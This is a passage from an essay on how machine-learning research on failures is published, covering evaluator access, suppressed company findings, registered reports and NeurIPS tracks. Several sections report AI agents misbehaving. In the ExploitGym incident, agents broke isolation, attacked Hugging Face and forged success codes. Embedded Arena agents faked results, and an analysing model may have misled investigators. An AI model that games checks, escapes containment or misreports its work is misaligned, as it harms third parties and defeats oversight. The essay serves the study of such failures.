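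The European Union goes further. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most advanced general-purpose models, agree to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access. That access includes the most capable version on the market, a version with the fewest safeguards, and any available record of the model's reasoning. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators for testing or publishing if the evaluators follow rules such as not misusing private data. Companies also can't delay publication by more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, except in unusual cases.

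The code is voluntary, and its drafters assumed that the obligations behind it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, and xAI signed the safety chapter, but Meta had declined as of January 2026, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Each company sets its own criteria for choosing evaluators, and the promised access covers only models already on the market.

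In the United States, protection still depends mostly on companies' goodwill. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research. But the chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people for finding security flaws, told CyberScoop in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. HackerOne (2026) launched a safe harbor for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue authorized testers and to support them if someone else does.

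*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviews ten state measures, four of them already law. They don't restrict researchers, but they also don't protect those who use an advanced model for authorized security work. Disclose.io infers that a company with a legal duty to guard against cyberattacks will have one more reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking.

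### Findings that companies held back

Researchers inside a company have access that outsiders lack, but they need permission to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. The new policy required several approvals and delayed certain papers by six months, according to a summary of the report, *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Former staff said the company was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or expose weaknesses in its Gemini model. It also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, so protecting its own image can't have been the only motive.

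A study that is delayed six months and then spends twenty weeks in review at NeurIPS comes out almost eleven months after the authors finish it, when users may have moved on to a newer model. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs* (2026) describes an analysis suggesting that the stricter rules made DeepMind less attractive to researchers. DeepMind did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

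OpenAI faced a similar accusation about its economic research. The economist Tom Cunningham left in September 2025 after telling colleagues that his team was under pressure to advocate for the company. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that, according to WIRED's sources, OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish unfavorable findings, such as evidence of job losses. OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should discuss hard subjects but also had to take responsibility for outcomes because it puts AI into the world.

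The complaint was about which results OpenAI releases, so expanding the research does not address it. But much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources and concerns AI's effects on the economy, not failures of OpenAI's models. Miles Brundage, who left as head of policy research in 2024, made a milder criticism. He wrote that so many people reviewed OpenAI's publications that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

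### Failures published as reports

Companies also report failures of their own models, often in system cards, which describe what a model can do, how it performed in safety tests, and its known faults. Strauss and colleagues left system cards out of their count, so they missed some of what companies disclose.

The quality of these reports has varied. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes a detailed report on Gemini 2.5 Pro that came out months after the model. Meta's report on Llama 4 was short on detail, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model. The European code sets a higher standard by asking for all the test results needed to understand a model's most serious risks, with at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant test. The random choice makes it harder for companies to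 show only flattering answers. But reports under the code go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may not see them.

Outside investigators can study failures in more depth if a company gives them access. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into software through a specified flaw. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating why the agents did this. They published the results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

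The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible, and agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret codes that proved success. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they got the codes, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the codes alone would have been enough to pass.

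No outsider could have discovered this by sending prompts to a public chatbot. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They used about $400,000 in free computing credit from OpenAI, far more than most university teams could spend in six days. OpenAI also had to switch off safety filters that were interfering with the analysis.

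As a condition of this access, OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove any nonpublic information other than the general scope and terms. The agreement also excluded the questions of how the behavior arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR says the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editing decisions. A commenter on the investigation's LessWrong post called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the same freedom as those who examine transport accidents.

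The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, even though it accounted for about 5% of the agents under investigation. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

| | Conference paper | System card | METR's investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
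| Speed | About 20 weeks from submission to decision at NeurIPS | Often at the model's release, but sometimes months later | Four weeks from agreement to publication |
| Access | Usually public models and data, unless the authors work for the company | The company's own models and records | Internal transcripts, but not the main model |
| Outside review | Anonymous reviewers | Depends on the company | Comments and redactions by OpenAI |
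| Independence | Varies with the authors' employer and funding | None, unless outsiders contribute | No payment, but a limited scope |

METR's report came out faster and explains more than most conference papers could, but other researchers can't repeat the analysis because the transcripts are not public.

OpenAI also wrote a report on the attack, and the UK government's AI Security Institute has reported unsanctioned behavior by agents during its cybersecurity tests. METR's May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* documents dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

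### How much company research is about safety

Conference counts miss research that companies publish on their own websites, but counting those publications may not fill this gap. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) examined 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind, using a language model to sort them by title alone. The share about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety.

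These trends are a weak measure of how much safety research each company does. The count left out a separate site where Anthropic publishes many of its safety studies. DeepMind's list includes a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots, which lowers the proportion about safety. The count also gives a short post the same weight as a year-long project, as its author acknowledges.

Secrecy distorts any such measure, including the 16% that Strauss and colleagues found. Suppose a company completes 20 safety studies and 80 others. If it publishes everything, safety makes up 20% of its publications. If it withholds half of the other studies for competitive reasons, the share rises to 33%, although the number of safety studies hasn't changed. If it withholds unfavorable safety results instead, the share falls.

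### How much depends on where one looks

Conference counts probably understate research on the most advanced models, especially on subjects the main conferences barely cover, such as whether safeguards hold when a model tries to evade them. That work often needs internal access to the models, and some of it appears in reports instead of conference papers. Nobody has counted these reports or checked how careful they are, so it is unclear how much of the apparent shortage they offset.

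Looking beyond conference papers is less helpful for finding studies of failure and risk in systems in everyday use. Universities publish few such studies, even as preprints, and companies, which have the data, publish little about several of the main risks. Giving outside researchers better access would probably do more to increase this work than making peer review fairer.

Limited access to models can't explain the shortage of other failure studies. Nobody needs a company's permission to tune an old baseline properly, check whether the same patients appear in both the training and test data, or rebuild a published method. McGreivy and Hakim used standard solvers, in one case on a laptop, to show how weak the baselines in fluid simulation were. The time such work takes and the credit it earns are better explanations for the shortage. Publishing the work as a report would make it available,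 but a doctoral student would still have no conference paper to show a hiring committee.

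## Registered reports and preregistration

A doctoral student can spend nine months on a failure study and then have it rejected because reviewers find the result disappointing. A journal that uses registered reports accepts or rejects a study based on its question and method, before anyone knows the result.

### Two stages of review

In Stage 1, before collecting any data, authors submit an introduction, their hypotheses, and a detailed plan for the experiment and its analysis. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the plan could answer it. If so, the journal grants acceptance in principle, a promise to publish the finished paper however the results turn out. The authors then run the study, and in Stage 2 reviewers check that the authors followed the plan and drew sensible conclusions. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists,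 authors can make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval, but they may add exploratory analyses.

The journal *Cortex* launched registered reports in 2013, and more than 300 journals have since adopted the format. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot's *Registered reports* (2019) traces the idea to the mid-1970s, when the parapsychologist Martin Johnson introduced an early version at the *European Journal of Parapsychology*.

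To preregister a study, researchers deposit their hypotheses and analysis plan in a registry such as AsPredicted, which records the date so that readers can later compare the plan with the paper. The journal makes no commitment to publish, so reviewers can still reject the paper for a negative result, and the researchers can still decide not to write up the study. Researchers often use "preregistration" and "registered report" interchangeably. *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (2026) treats them as synonyms, and *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that people who debate preregistration may or may not mean a plan that reviewers have approved.

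Acceptance in principle gives authors less reason to adjust an analysis until it looks good and stops reviewers from favoring positive results. But it doesn't change which questions reviewers find interesting. A reviewer who thinks everyone already suspects the rulers are a problem can reject the plan for the mole study as easily as the finished paper.

The format also reduces the work lost to rejection. In the earlier invented comparison, a failure study took nine months and had a 39% chance of acceptance within three submissions. If planning takes two of those months, and the researcher does the other seven months' work only if a journal accepts the plan, the expected working time falls to 4.7 months and accepted papers per year of work rise from 0.51 to 0.99. If the chance of acceptance per submission also rose from 15% to 25%, the figure would be 1.15, almost the same as the method paper's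 1.16.

But method papers could use the format too. If planning took two of a method paper's six months, method papers would yield 1.61 acceptances per year and again lead failure studies, by a factor of 1.4. A conference that wanted more failure studies would do better to reserve the format for them.

### Evidence from psychology

*An Excess of Positive Results*, by Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, compared the 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

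The gap is far too large to be chance, but the format may not have caused it. Researchers with risky hypotheses gain more from a guarantee of publication than those with safe ones, and skeptics who want to re-test a famous finding may also be drawn to the format. Such studies would have produced more negative results under any rules. Scheel and colleagues say only that reduced publication bias, fewer false positives, or both plausibly contributed.

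Still, the choice of hypotheses can't explain the whole difference between 96% and 44%. Psychologists usually aim for 80% power, and many experiments have less, so even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers had been true, no more than about 80% of the experiments would have supported them. The 96% must therefore be partly due to negative results going unpublished or to analyses that found effects that weren't there. The 44% is more plausible, since 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate would produce roughly that figure if about half the hypotheses were true.

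In *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports* (2021), Soderberg and others found that reviewers rated registered reports much higher than ordinary papers for rigor and overall quality, and about the same for novelty and creativity. The study tested whether accepting papers before the results are in might attract dull or careless work. As *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes, 353 researchers reviewed 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers, paired by topic. Half the pairs also shared a lead author or a journal. The reviewers rated each paper on 19 criteria, eight of them before they learned the results, and ordinary papers did not score higher on any.

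Matching some pairs by author helps answer the objection that better researchers choose the format. But 29 papers is a small sample, and early adopters may have taken unusual care.

The evidence for preregistration without a journal's promise to publish is weaker. *Preregistration in practice* summarizes two comparisons in which preregistered studies, some of them registered reports, had fewer positive results than other studies (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%). Its own comparison found no such difference. In economics, Abel Brodeur and others examined randomized trials from 15 leading journals between 2018 and 2021. According to the abstract in the Royal Society's *The promises and pitfalls of preregistration* (2024), they found no sign that preregistration by itself reduced publication bias or p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result).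 Both appeared lower when researchers had also registered a detailed analysis plan. Many economists had registered too little detail to limit what they could do once they had the data.

### The NeurIPS workshops

Machine learning researchers have tried the full two-stage format, under the name of preregistration. *The pre-registration experiment* (Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, 2020) announced a NeurIPS workshop that would review proposals containing no results. Authors had to argue from theory or earlier evidence that an idea was worth testing. The organizers hoped this would weaken the pressure to beat the state of the art, which they blamed for the omission of negative results.

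PMLR's proceedings, *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020), contain 23 finished papers. The organizers accepted at least one more proposal, *Policy Convergence Under the Influence of Antagonistic Agents in Markov Games* (2020). Its author's website lists the results as forthcoming in the proceedings, but they are not there. The total number of accepted proposals is unclear, so the completion rate is too.

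The 2021 workshop was smaller. Its website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, lists ten accepted proposals, but dblp's contents list, *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021), shows only three finished papers in the proceedings. The other seven teams may have published elsewhere, failed the second review, or given up. Proposals were due in September 2021 and results in May 2022, and a student might well have moved on by then. Hiring committees probably also give less weight to a workshop paper than to a main conference paper.

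Unfinished studies can bring back the bias that registered reports are meant to remove. If authors complete the experiments that are going well and drop the rest, readers will again see mostly successes. The journal's promise to publish whatever the results only helps if authors want the publication enough to finish.

*The pre-registration workshop*, which Albanie, Henriques and colleagues wrote before the 2021 results were due, called the 2020 workshop a successful pilot and reported several requests to repeat it. In 2024, Karl and colleagues concluded that preregistration had not caught on in machine learning, which they blamed partly on the field's speed and on researchers' need to stay flexible.

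Neighboring fields have gone further. The software maintenance conference ICSME is continuing its registered reports track with the journal *Empirical Software Engineering*, although the two were still finalizing their agreement for the year when ICSME issued its *Call for Registrations* (2026). In *New Journal*, Coretta (2026) announced a linguistics journal devoted entirely to registered reports, which opened in February 2026. In machine learning, the format still seems to be confined to workshops, including one in computer vision in 2026.

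In *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"*, Massacci (2026) proposes a more radical change for software engineering. Conferences would publish proposals one year, and anyone could submit a report of the results the next. Both would count as full publications. The person who ran the experiment would then often have no stake in the idea, and a negative result would earn the same credit as a positive one. But a year's delay could be too long for studies of chatbots, which their makers may replace within months.

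### Preregistering a predictive model

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) presents a lighter procedure that needs no reviewers. Before training a model, researchers record what they want to predict, which data they will use, how they will filter it, how they will measure success, and which baselines they will compare the model against. Before testing it, they record the final model and its settings, any changes to the original plan, and whether they have already looked at the test data.

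Hofman and colleagues show why researchers need to make these choices early, using a study of how widely social media posts spread. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten re-posts was right almost 100% of the time, mainly because very few posts do. When the task was to predict the number of re-posts, the model explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result.

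Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use the form in 90-minute sessions to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several had trouble committing to a plan, for instance on how to fill in missing answers. Afterward, the students were asked what they would do if the test score came out lower than expected. Three said they would stick to the plan. The other three described going back to the test data, which would make the final score misleadingly favorable unless they disclosed it. Five of the six saw benefits in the procedure, but some complained about the extra time, and others noted that a dishonest researcher could easily ignore the plan.

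Even honest researchers can fail to enforce a preregistered plan. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) reports a negative result about ways of shrinking language models. The project included a program meant to enforce the preregistration, but the paper states that there is no evidence it ever ran.

### When experiments are cheap

Preregistration is most convincing when the data don't exist yet. A psychologist who has not recruited any participants can't know how they will behave, but a machine learning researcher can often run the whole experiment in an afternoon, keep the version that worked, and then register it. Some economists have concluded that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds.

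Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that the low cost of these experiments makes preregistration more necessary. To show how much researchers' choices can affect results, she tested whether language models are subject to anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate toward it. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the model, the instructions and the treatment of outliers, among other things. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some none, and some a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as proof of a robust finding.

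Vaccaro therefore asks researchers on her form how many prompts and models they tried before registering. They could lie, but lying on a dated public form is riskier than saying nothing. She also argues that releasing code isn't enough, because other people can rerun the released experiment but can't see the versions the researchers abandoned.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers register their prompts, their analysis and a rule for which models qualify, then run the study on the first qualifying model released afterward. Because that model has not been released when they register, they cannot tune the experiment to it.

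They tried this on two questions with known answers, using 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models. In one, the models had to say which peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. Presumably none were, so a rate of 3% or more counted as a false finding. In the other, the models compared people's food diaries from two consecutive days. The second day should have had fewer calories about half the time, so a rate of 53% or more counted as a false finding. When a configuration produced a false finding on one model, it didn't produce one on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries, or about 73% in both.

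The diary result is weaker evidence of differences between models than it seems. Each rate came from at most 100 diary pairs, and 100 coin flips produce 53 or more heads 31% of the time. A finding due purely to chance would therefore disappear on a second try 69% of the time, even with the same model. The procedure still works in such cases because it forces a second try, but new diaries might have worked nearly as well.

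### Models that change and reviewers who are busy

A researcher who followed this procedure on a random day in the study period would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next model. The same pace is a problem for registered reports. The 20 models came out in under ten months, and at that rate about nine more would appear during the twenty weeks NeurIPS takes to reach a decision. A plan that named one model could be out of date before the authors were allowed to begin. They could instead register a rule, such as testing the three highest-scoring models available on the day of acceptance.

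Reviewing registered reports twice would add about 25% to reviewers' work if each submission has a 25% chance of acceptance and authors submit a paper up to three times. An ordinary paper would then go through 2.3 rounds of review on average. A registered report would need a Stage 2 review only if its plan was accepted, which adds about 0.6 rounds. That could still be too much for conferences that already can't find enough reviewers. Plans are also harder to judge superficially, because they have no score.

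### A registered report on the mole classifier

A registered report would work well for testing the suspicion that mole classifiers rely on rulers in the images, because the hypothesis is specific and either result would be informative.

| Part of the plan | What the authors commit to |
|---|---|
| Classifiers | The three with the highest scores on a named benchmark on the day of acceptance |
| Photographs | 785 melanomas with a ruler and 785 without, which a hospital releases only after acceptance |
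| Main test | Whether the classifiers miss more of the melanomas without a ruler |
| Test of the cause | Whether misses rise when the authors paint out the rulers |
| Check on the software | Each classifier must first come within one point of its published score |
| Negative finding | The 95% margin of error rules out a gap of five points or more |
| Exploratory work | Any other patterns in the missed melanomas, reported separately |

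With 785 photographs in each group, the study would have a 90% chance of detecting an increase in misses from 8% to 13%. If rulers made no difference, the margin of error would be about 2.7 points, so the study could usually rule out a five-point gap. Reviewers can check this arithmetic in Stage 1 and ask for more photographs if they care about smaller gaps. In an ordinary submission, they could only object that the finished study was too small.

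The hospital holds back the photographs because authors who already had them could run the tests in secret and register only the hypotheses that succeeded. Finding a hospital willing to do this could easily take longer than running the classifiers.

Registered reports would not have helped anyone notice the rulers. That came from browsing through mistakes with no hypothesis in mind, so a Stage 1 reviewer would have had nothing to assess. The format also doesn't suit a refutation that depends on reading a proof or finding the same patients in the training and test data, because the critic knows the answer as soon as the problem is clear enough to describe. Incidents are even harder to plan for. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, investigators had to work out what to ask while reading the transcripts. They could not have registered that investigation, but they could have registered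 a follow-up experiment on a question it raised, whether impossible tasks make agents more likely to cheat.

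## Conference tracks for evaluation, negative results, replication and refutation

Registered reports remain marginal in machine learning. Conferences have more often supported work that reviewers undervalue by opening a track, a division with its own call for papers and review criteria. NeurIPS has gone furthest, and by 2026 it had a track for evaluations and datasets, a track for reproducibility studies, and a label for negative results in its main track. Some researchers want it to add a track for refutations.

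A track can raise a failure study's chance of acceptance, and perhaps its prestige, but it doesn't shorten the work. In the hypothetical comparison of two projects, the failure study would need a 49% chance of acceptance in each round to yield as many papers per year of work as a method paper with a 25% chance.

### The Datasets and Benchmarks track

NeurIPS founded its Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021 in response to a complaint much like the one about failure studies. Explaining the decision, Vanschoren and Yeung wrote that NeurIPS gave researchers too little incentive to work on data and benchmarks, and cited the lack of such papers as evidence. They also thought the main track's criteria might not suit this work. Schaeffer and colleagues use this reasoning as a precedent for the refutations track they propose.

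Submissions to the track doubled each year through 2024, reaching 1,820, according to NeurIPS's review of the 2025 track. In 2025 they rose by 10%, to 1,995, while main-track submissions rose by about 38%. Part of the slowdown may be due to NeurIPS's new requirement that authors put their data in a permanent public repository with a machine-readable description.

The track seems to have produced mainly new benchmarks. In 2025, 84% of the papers it accepted introduced a new dataset. Some of those may still be failure studies. For example, a new dataset of phone photographs of moles could show that the best classifier misses melanomas. At most 16% of the papers examined existing datasets, tools or practices without adding a dataset. NeurIPS does not report how many of the accepted papers had a failure as their main result.

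Citations probably give researchers the same incentive. Everyone who reports a score on a benchmark cites the paper that introduced it, but an audit of an old benchmark has no users who would cite it in this way. Few of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues examined included statistical tests, so having more benchmarks did not guarantee careful ones.

NeurIPS surveyed 851 of the track's authors and 155 of its reviewers after announcing the 2025 decisions. Of the authors, 58% agreed that the new data requirements had made reviews fairer or more thorough, 15% saw little effect, and 25% thought review quality needed to improve. The dissatisfied authors' complaints included reviewers who hardly took part in the discussion, AI-written feedback, and too much emphasis on new methods over real-world impact. The last complaint suggests that some reviewers applied the main track's preferences,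 which this track was meant to avoid, but NeurIPS does not say how many authors raised it.

Only about 6% of the track's 2,680 reviewers answered a survey, and 11% of those who did said they had judged papers without looking at the datasets. The true share may be higher, because the reviewers who answered were probably more conscientious than average.

### Evaluation as a subject in its own right

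In 2026 NeurIPS renamed the track to Evaluations and Datasets. NeurIPS explained that as models become more standardized, scientific conclusions depend more often on how researchers test those models. A paper can now be entirely about evaluation, which NeurIPS defines broadly to include benchmarks, audits, user studies and red-teaming. Authors may show when and why a benchmark fails, repeat someone else's evaluation, or present a negative result, and they don't have to "beat a baseline".

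Authors choose one of eight contribution types, each with slightly different reviewing criteria. One type is "Reproducibility, Auditing, and Stress-Testing of Evaluations". In its reviewing guidelines for the track, NeurIPS counts exposing a failure as a form of originality and asks reviewers whether a negative result is "deep and carefully controlled". These criteria are close to the standards for a careful study of failure, and they don't require a surprising result. NeurIPS now also requires authors who release a dataset to explain what claims it can support and under what assumptions.

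The study of whether mole classifiers rely on rulers would fit this track well. NeurIPS offers a similar paper, *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* by Gu and others, as one of its models for the track. It reports negative results from experiments on AI for healthcare, and NeurIPS considers it a better match for this track than for the main one because it focuses on evaluation.

Replications of new methods fit less clearly. The reproducibility submission type covers earlier evaluations, so a team that rebuilt the mole training method and found no improvement would have to present its work as an analysis of how people test classifiers or submit it elsewhere.

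Reviewers also have limited means of checking an audit. An analytical paper may be submitted without code if it includes a justification and enough detail for reviewers to assess its claims. Reviewers in this track may not use AI at all, so they can't run a tool like the code auditor that Iversen and colleagues built partly for reviewers.

Papers in the track have the same formal status as main-track papers. NeurIPS (2026) publishes them in the same proceedings and promises an "equally stringent" review, allowing for the track's own guidelines. The track also does well in awards. NeurIPS (2026) gave it three of the year's nine paper awards, chosen from 15 candidates, while the main track received six from about 85 candidates. In 2025 the track had less than a tenth as many submissions as the main track.

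It is too early to tell whether the new name has led to more failure studies. NeurIPS does not appear to have published the track's 2026 acceptance figures, either in total or by contribution type, and the unofficial count by Sokolov and Kogan covers only the main track. Even a large increase in submissions might not mean more failure studies, because NeurIPS expects the wider scope to attract papers that would previously have gone to the main track.

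### The Negative Results label

Main-track authors in 2026 also had to choose a contribution type. They could select "Negative Results" if their main contribution was understanding a negative result. Neither authors nor reviewers could change the type later. Reviewers use the same form for every type but interpret its criteria differently depending on the type.

A result under this label must be surprising and important, but it does not have to include a remedy. NeurIPS adds that a negative result about something few people would need or want is not significant.

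NeurIPS sets an equally high bar for only one other type, "Concept & Feasibility", which covers bold ideas too large to validate in a single paper. A high bar makes sense there because the evidence is incomplete, so reviewers should accept the risk only when the possible benefit is great. A careful negative result may have complete evidence, so the argument for holding it to the same bar has to be that most failures are too predictable to be informative.

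NeurIPS gives two papers as examples of "Negative Results", the fairness proof by Kleinberg and others and the random-label experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Both report sweeping results, are about a decade old, and became well known without any such label. Researchers deciding whether a routine but careful test belongs in the category have no similar example to compare it with.

A paper reporting such a test would probably do better under "General", because the general guidelines also credit new insight into existing methods and don't ask for surprise. The other label may therefore attract few papers. Its main practical benefit is that an author can cite its guidelines in the rebuttal if a reviewer demands a fix for the problem.

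A General paper can also report a failure in passing. Sokolov and Kogan describe Embedded Arena, a main-track paper in which AI agents install vision software on small chips and measure how well it runs. Some of the agents cheated by switching off the camera, feeding in dummy data, or programming the device to report success. This finding is useful, but the paper is about a way to improve software using feedback from real hardware.

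None of the six main-track papers that won awards in 2026 presents a failure as its main result. A runner-up on data compression comes closest. It studies a method that chooses the model giving the shortest combined description of the model and the data. The paper proves that total prediction error stays finite if the method misses the shortest description by a fixed number of bits, but that this guarantee can fail if it misses by a fixed percentage. Six papers are too few to show a preference for positive results, especially since negative results may have been a tiny share of submissions.

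NeurIPS has not said how many authors chose the label or how many of their papers it accepted. Even a small sample would be informative. If 100 papers carried the label and 15 were accepted, the margin of error would be about seven points, small enough to distinguish their acceptance rate from 25%. A low rate would not prove that reviewers were biased, since NeurIPS told them to be stricter with these papers, but authors would learn from it how much the label lowers their chances of acceptance.

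### The Reproducibility Challenge

Joelle Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge at ICLR in 2018 as a small experiment. Participants picked a published paper, tried to reproduce its results, and reported what happened. The challenge was useful for teaching, and the University of Amsterdam built a course around it. According to NeurIPS's announcement of the 2026 edition, the organizers later set out to make such work count as research. Reproducibility studies earn little credit because the field usually judges work by its novelty, so the organizers wanted to offer a publication that justified the effort.

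The challenge's organizers raised the rewards in steps. The early reports appeared in *ReScience*, a journal for reproductions of computational research. From 2023 they appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which has more prestige within machine learning. In 2022 and 2023 authors could also present posters at NeurIPS, and in 2025 the challenge held its own conference at Princeton. In 2026 it became an official NeurIPS track.

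To enter the track, a paper must first be accepted by TMLR. The journal's reviewers mainly judge whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. TMLR does not require a new method or a major impact. These criteria suit failure studies much better than a ranking by importance does, because a careful study of a modest question can pass. TMLR also has no limited program to fill, so a good paper does not lose its place to a more exciting one.

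Reviewers who don't care about a subject can still use the second question against a paper. Schaeffer and colleagues report that a researcher named Kirsch sent a critique to TMLR because the journal explicitly invites reproducibility studies. Kirsch had to push back hard against reviewers who did not care about the subject before the journal accepted the paper. This is only one case, but it shows how a reviewer can judge a paper on its importance when the criterion is only interest.

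TMLR marks some accepted papers with a Reproducibility Certification, which the NeurIPS track requires. In May 2026 it gave one to a study that revisits a published defense against malicious editing of people's photographs (TMLR, 2026). Counting certifications would be a poor way to count replications, though, because other certified papers look less like replications. In June it certified *Towards Representation Backdoor on CLIP via Concept Confusion*, whose title suggests a new attack on an image model (TMLR, 2026).

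Once TMLR has accepted and certified a paper, the challenge's committee only checks that it suits the track. The organizers value negative results and partial failures to reproduce as much as confirmations. They prefer studies that also test a claim in new settings or add an insight of their own, which brings back some of the demand for novelty that the challenge was meant to avoid. The preference is reasonable now that agents can rerun code with little effort, but someone who carefully confirms an important result and finds nothing else may still have trouble publishing the work.

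NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) also limits submissions to studies of papers that leading conferences and journals have published since 2025. This keeps attention on current work but excludes the results that researchers have been building on longest. The call would not accept a study like the one by Agarwal and others, who re-examined six years of research on deep reinforcement learning, or one that exposed the problems with Doc2Vec.

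The timetable carries some risk for authors as well. The track required a decision from TMLR by 30 September 2026. A team that submitted to TMLR in early June, when the organizers asked for expressions of interest, depended on the journal finishing its review within four months. The main track, by contrast, has a fixed decision date.

Reproducibility papers also have a lower formal status than papers in the Evaluations and Datasets track. They are published in TMLR, not in the NeurIPS proceedings, and their authors could present them only in Sydney, one of the conference's three sites. Whether a TMLR article presented at NeurIPS satisfies a hiring committee depends on how much the committee respects the journal.

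For 2026 the track accepted 16 papers, about one for every 490 in the main track. By comparison, NeurIPS's journal track, which is open to research on any subject, presented 64 papers from TMLR. The committee's check is light, so the track probably accepted only 16 because few eligible papers were submitted, not because the final selection was strict. The ICML challenge drew 1,221 participants, so replication itself is not so unpopular, but replication thorough enough for a journal remains scarce.

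### Workshops, and where each kind of study fits

Workshops offer an easier route to publication. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP met for the seventh time in 2026, alongside EMNLP, a major conference on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. Its organizers think the focus on benchmark gains makes negative results especially hard to publish in NLP.

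The workshop's criteria for negative results are broader than those of the NeurIPS main track. The workshop accepts a failed technique if many practitioners would have thought it reasonable to try and the paper offers some explanation for the failure, while the main track requires the failure to contradict a popular belief. People often think an idea is worth trying without being confident that it will work, and its failure then contradicts no such belief. The workshop also invites simple baselines that do suspiciously well, results that change with the hardware or the random starting point, and evidence that parts of a published system contribute less than its inventors reported.

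Papers can be up to four pages long, and decisions on those submitted by 1 June were due on 3 July. If another venue has rejected a paper, its authors can show the organizers the old reviews, which the new reviewers do not see. In 2026 the organizers planned to let authors nominate the work that had reported the original positive result, so that both sides could discuss the failure.

A workshop paper earns less credit than a conference paper, and four pages leave little room for the checks that make a negative result convincing. Researchers can therefore use a workshop to warn others about a dead end, but it is a poor place to publish nine months' work. The organizers partly address this problem by also accepting short abstracts of papers published elsewhere.

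An earlier series, Machine Learning Retrospectives, asked researchers to reassess their own published papers and correct mistakes in them. Schaeffer and colleagues mention that ICML and NeurIPS both hosted it in 2020.

The next table shows the most likely place at NeurIPS 2026 for each kind of failure study, using the mole classifier as the example. The matches are judgments based on the published criteria.

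| Study | Likeliest place | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The new training method brings no improvement | Main track, as a negative result | Few readers would find the failure surprising |
| The best classifier overlooks melanomas in phone pictures | Evaluations and Datasets | The authors must show what this means for how people test classifiers |
| A second team rebuilds the classifier and gets 84% at another hospital | Reproducibility track | TMLR must accept the paper first, and the original must date from 2025 or later |
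| The same patients appear in the training and test photographs | Evaluations and Datasets, as an audit | Reviewers may not care about the paper that made the mistake |
| A clinic's app breaks down on blurred pictures | Evaluations and Datasets, as a stress test | The authors need access to the app |
| Trusting the app could leave cancers untreated | Main track, as a general paper | The study has no new method and no benchmark |

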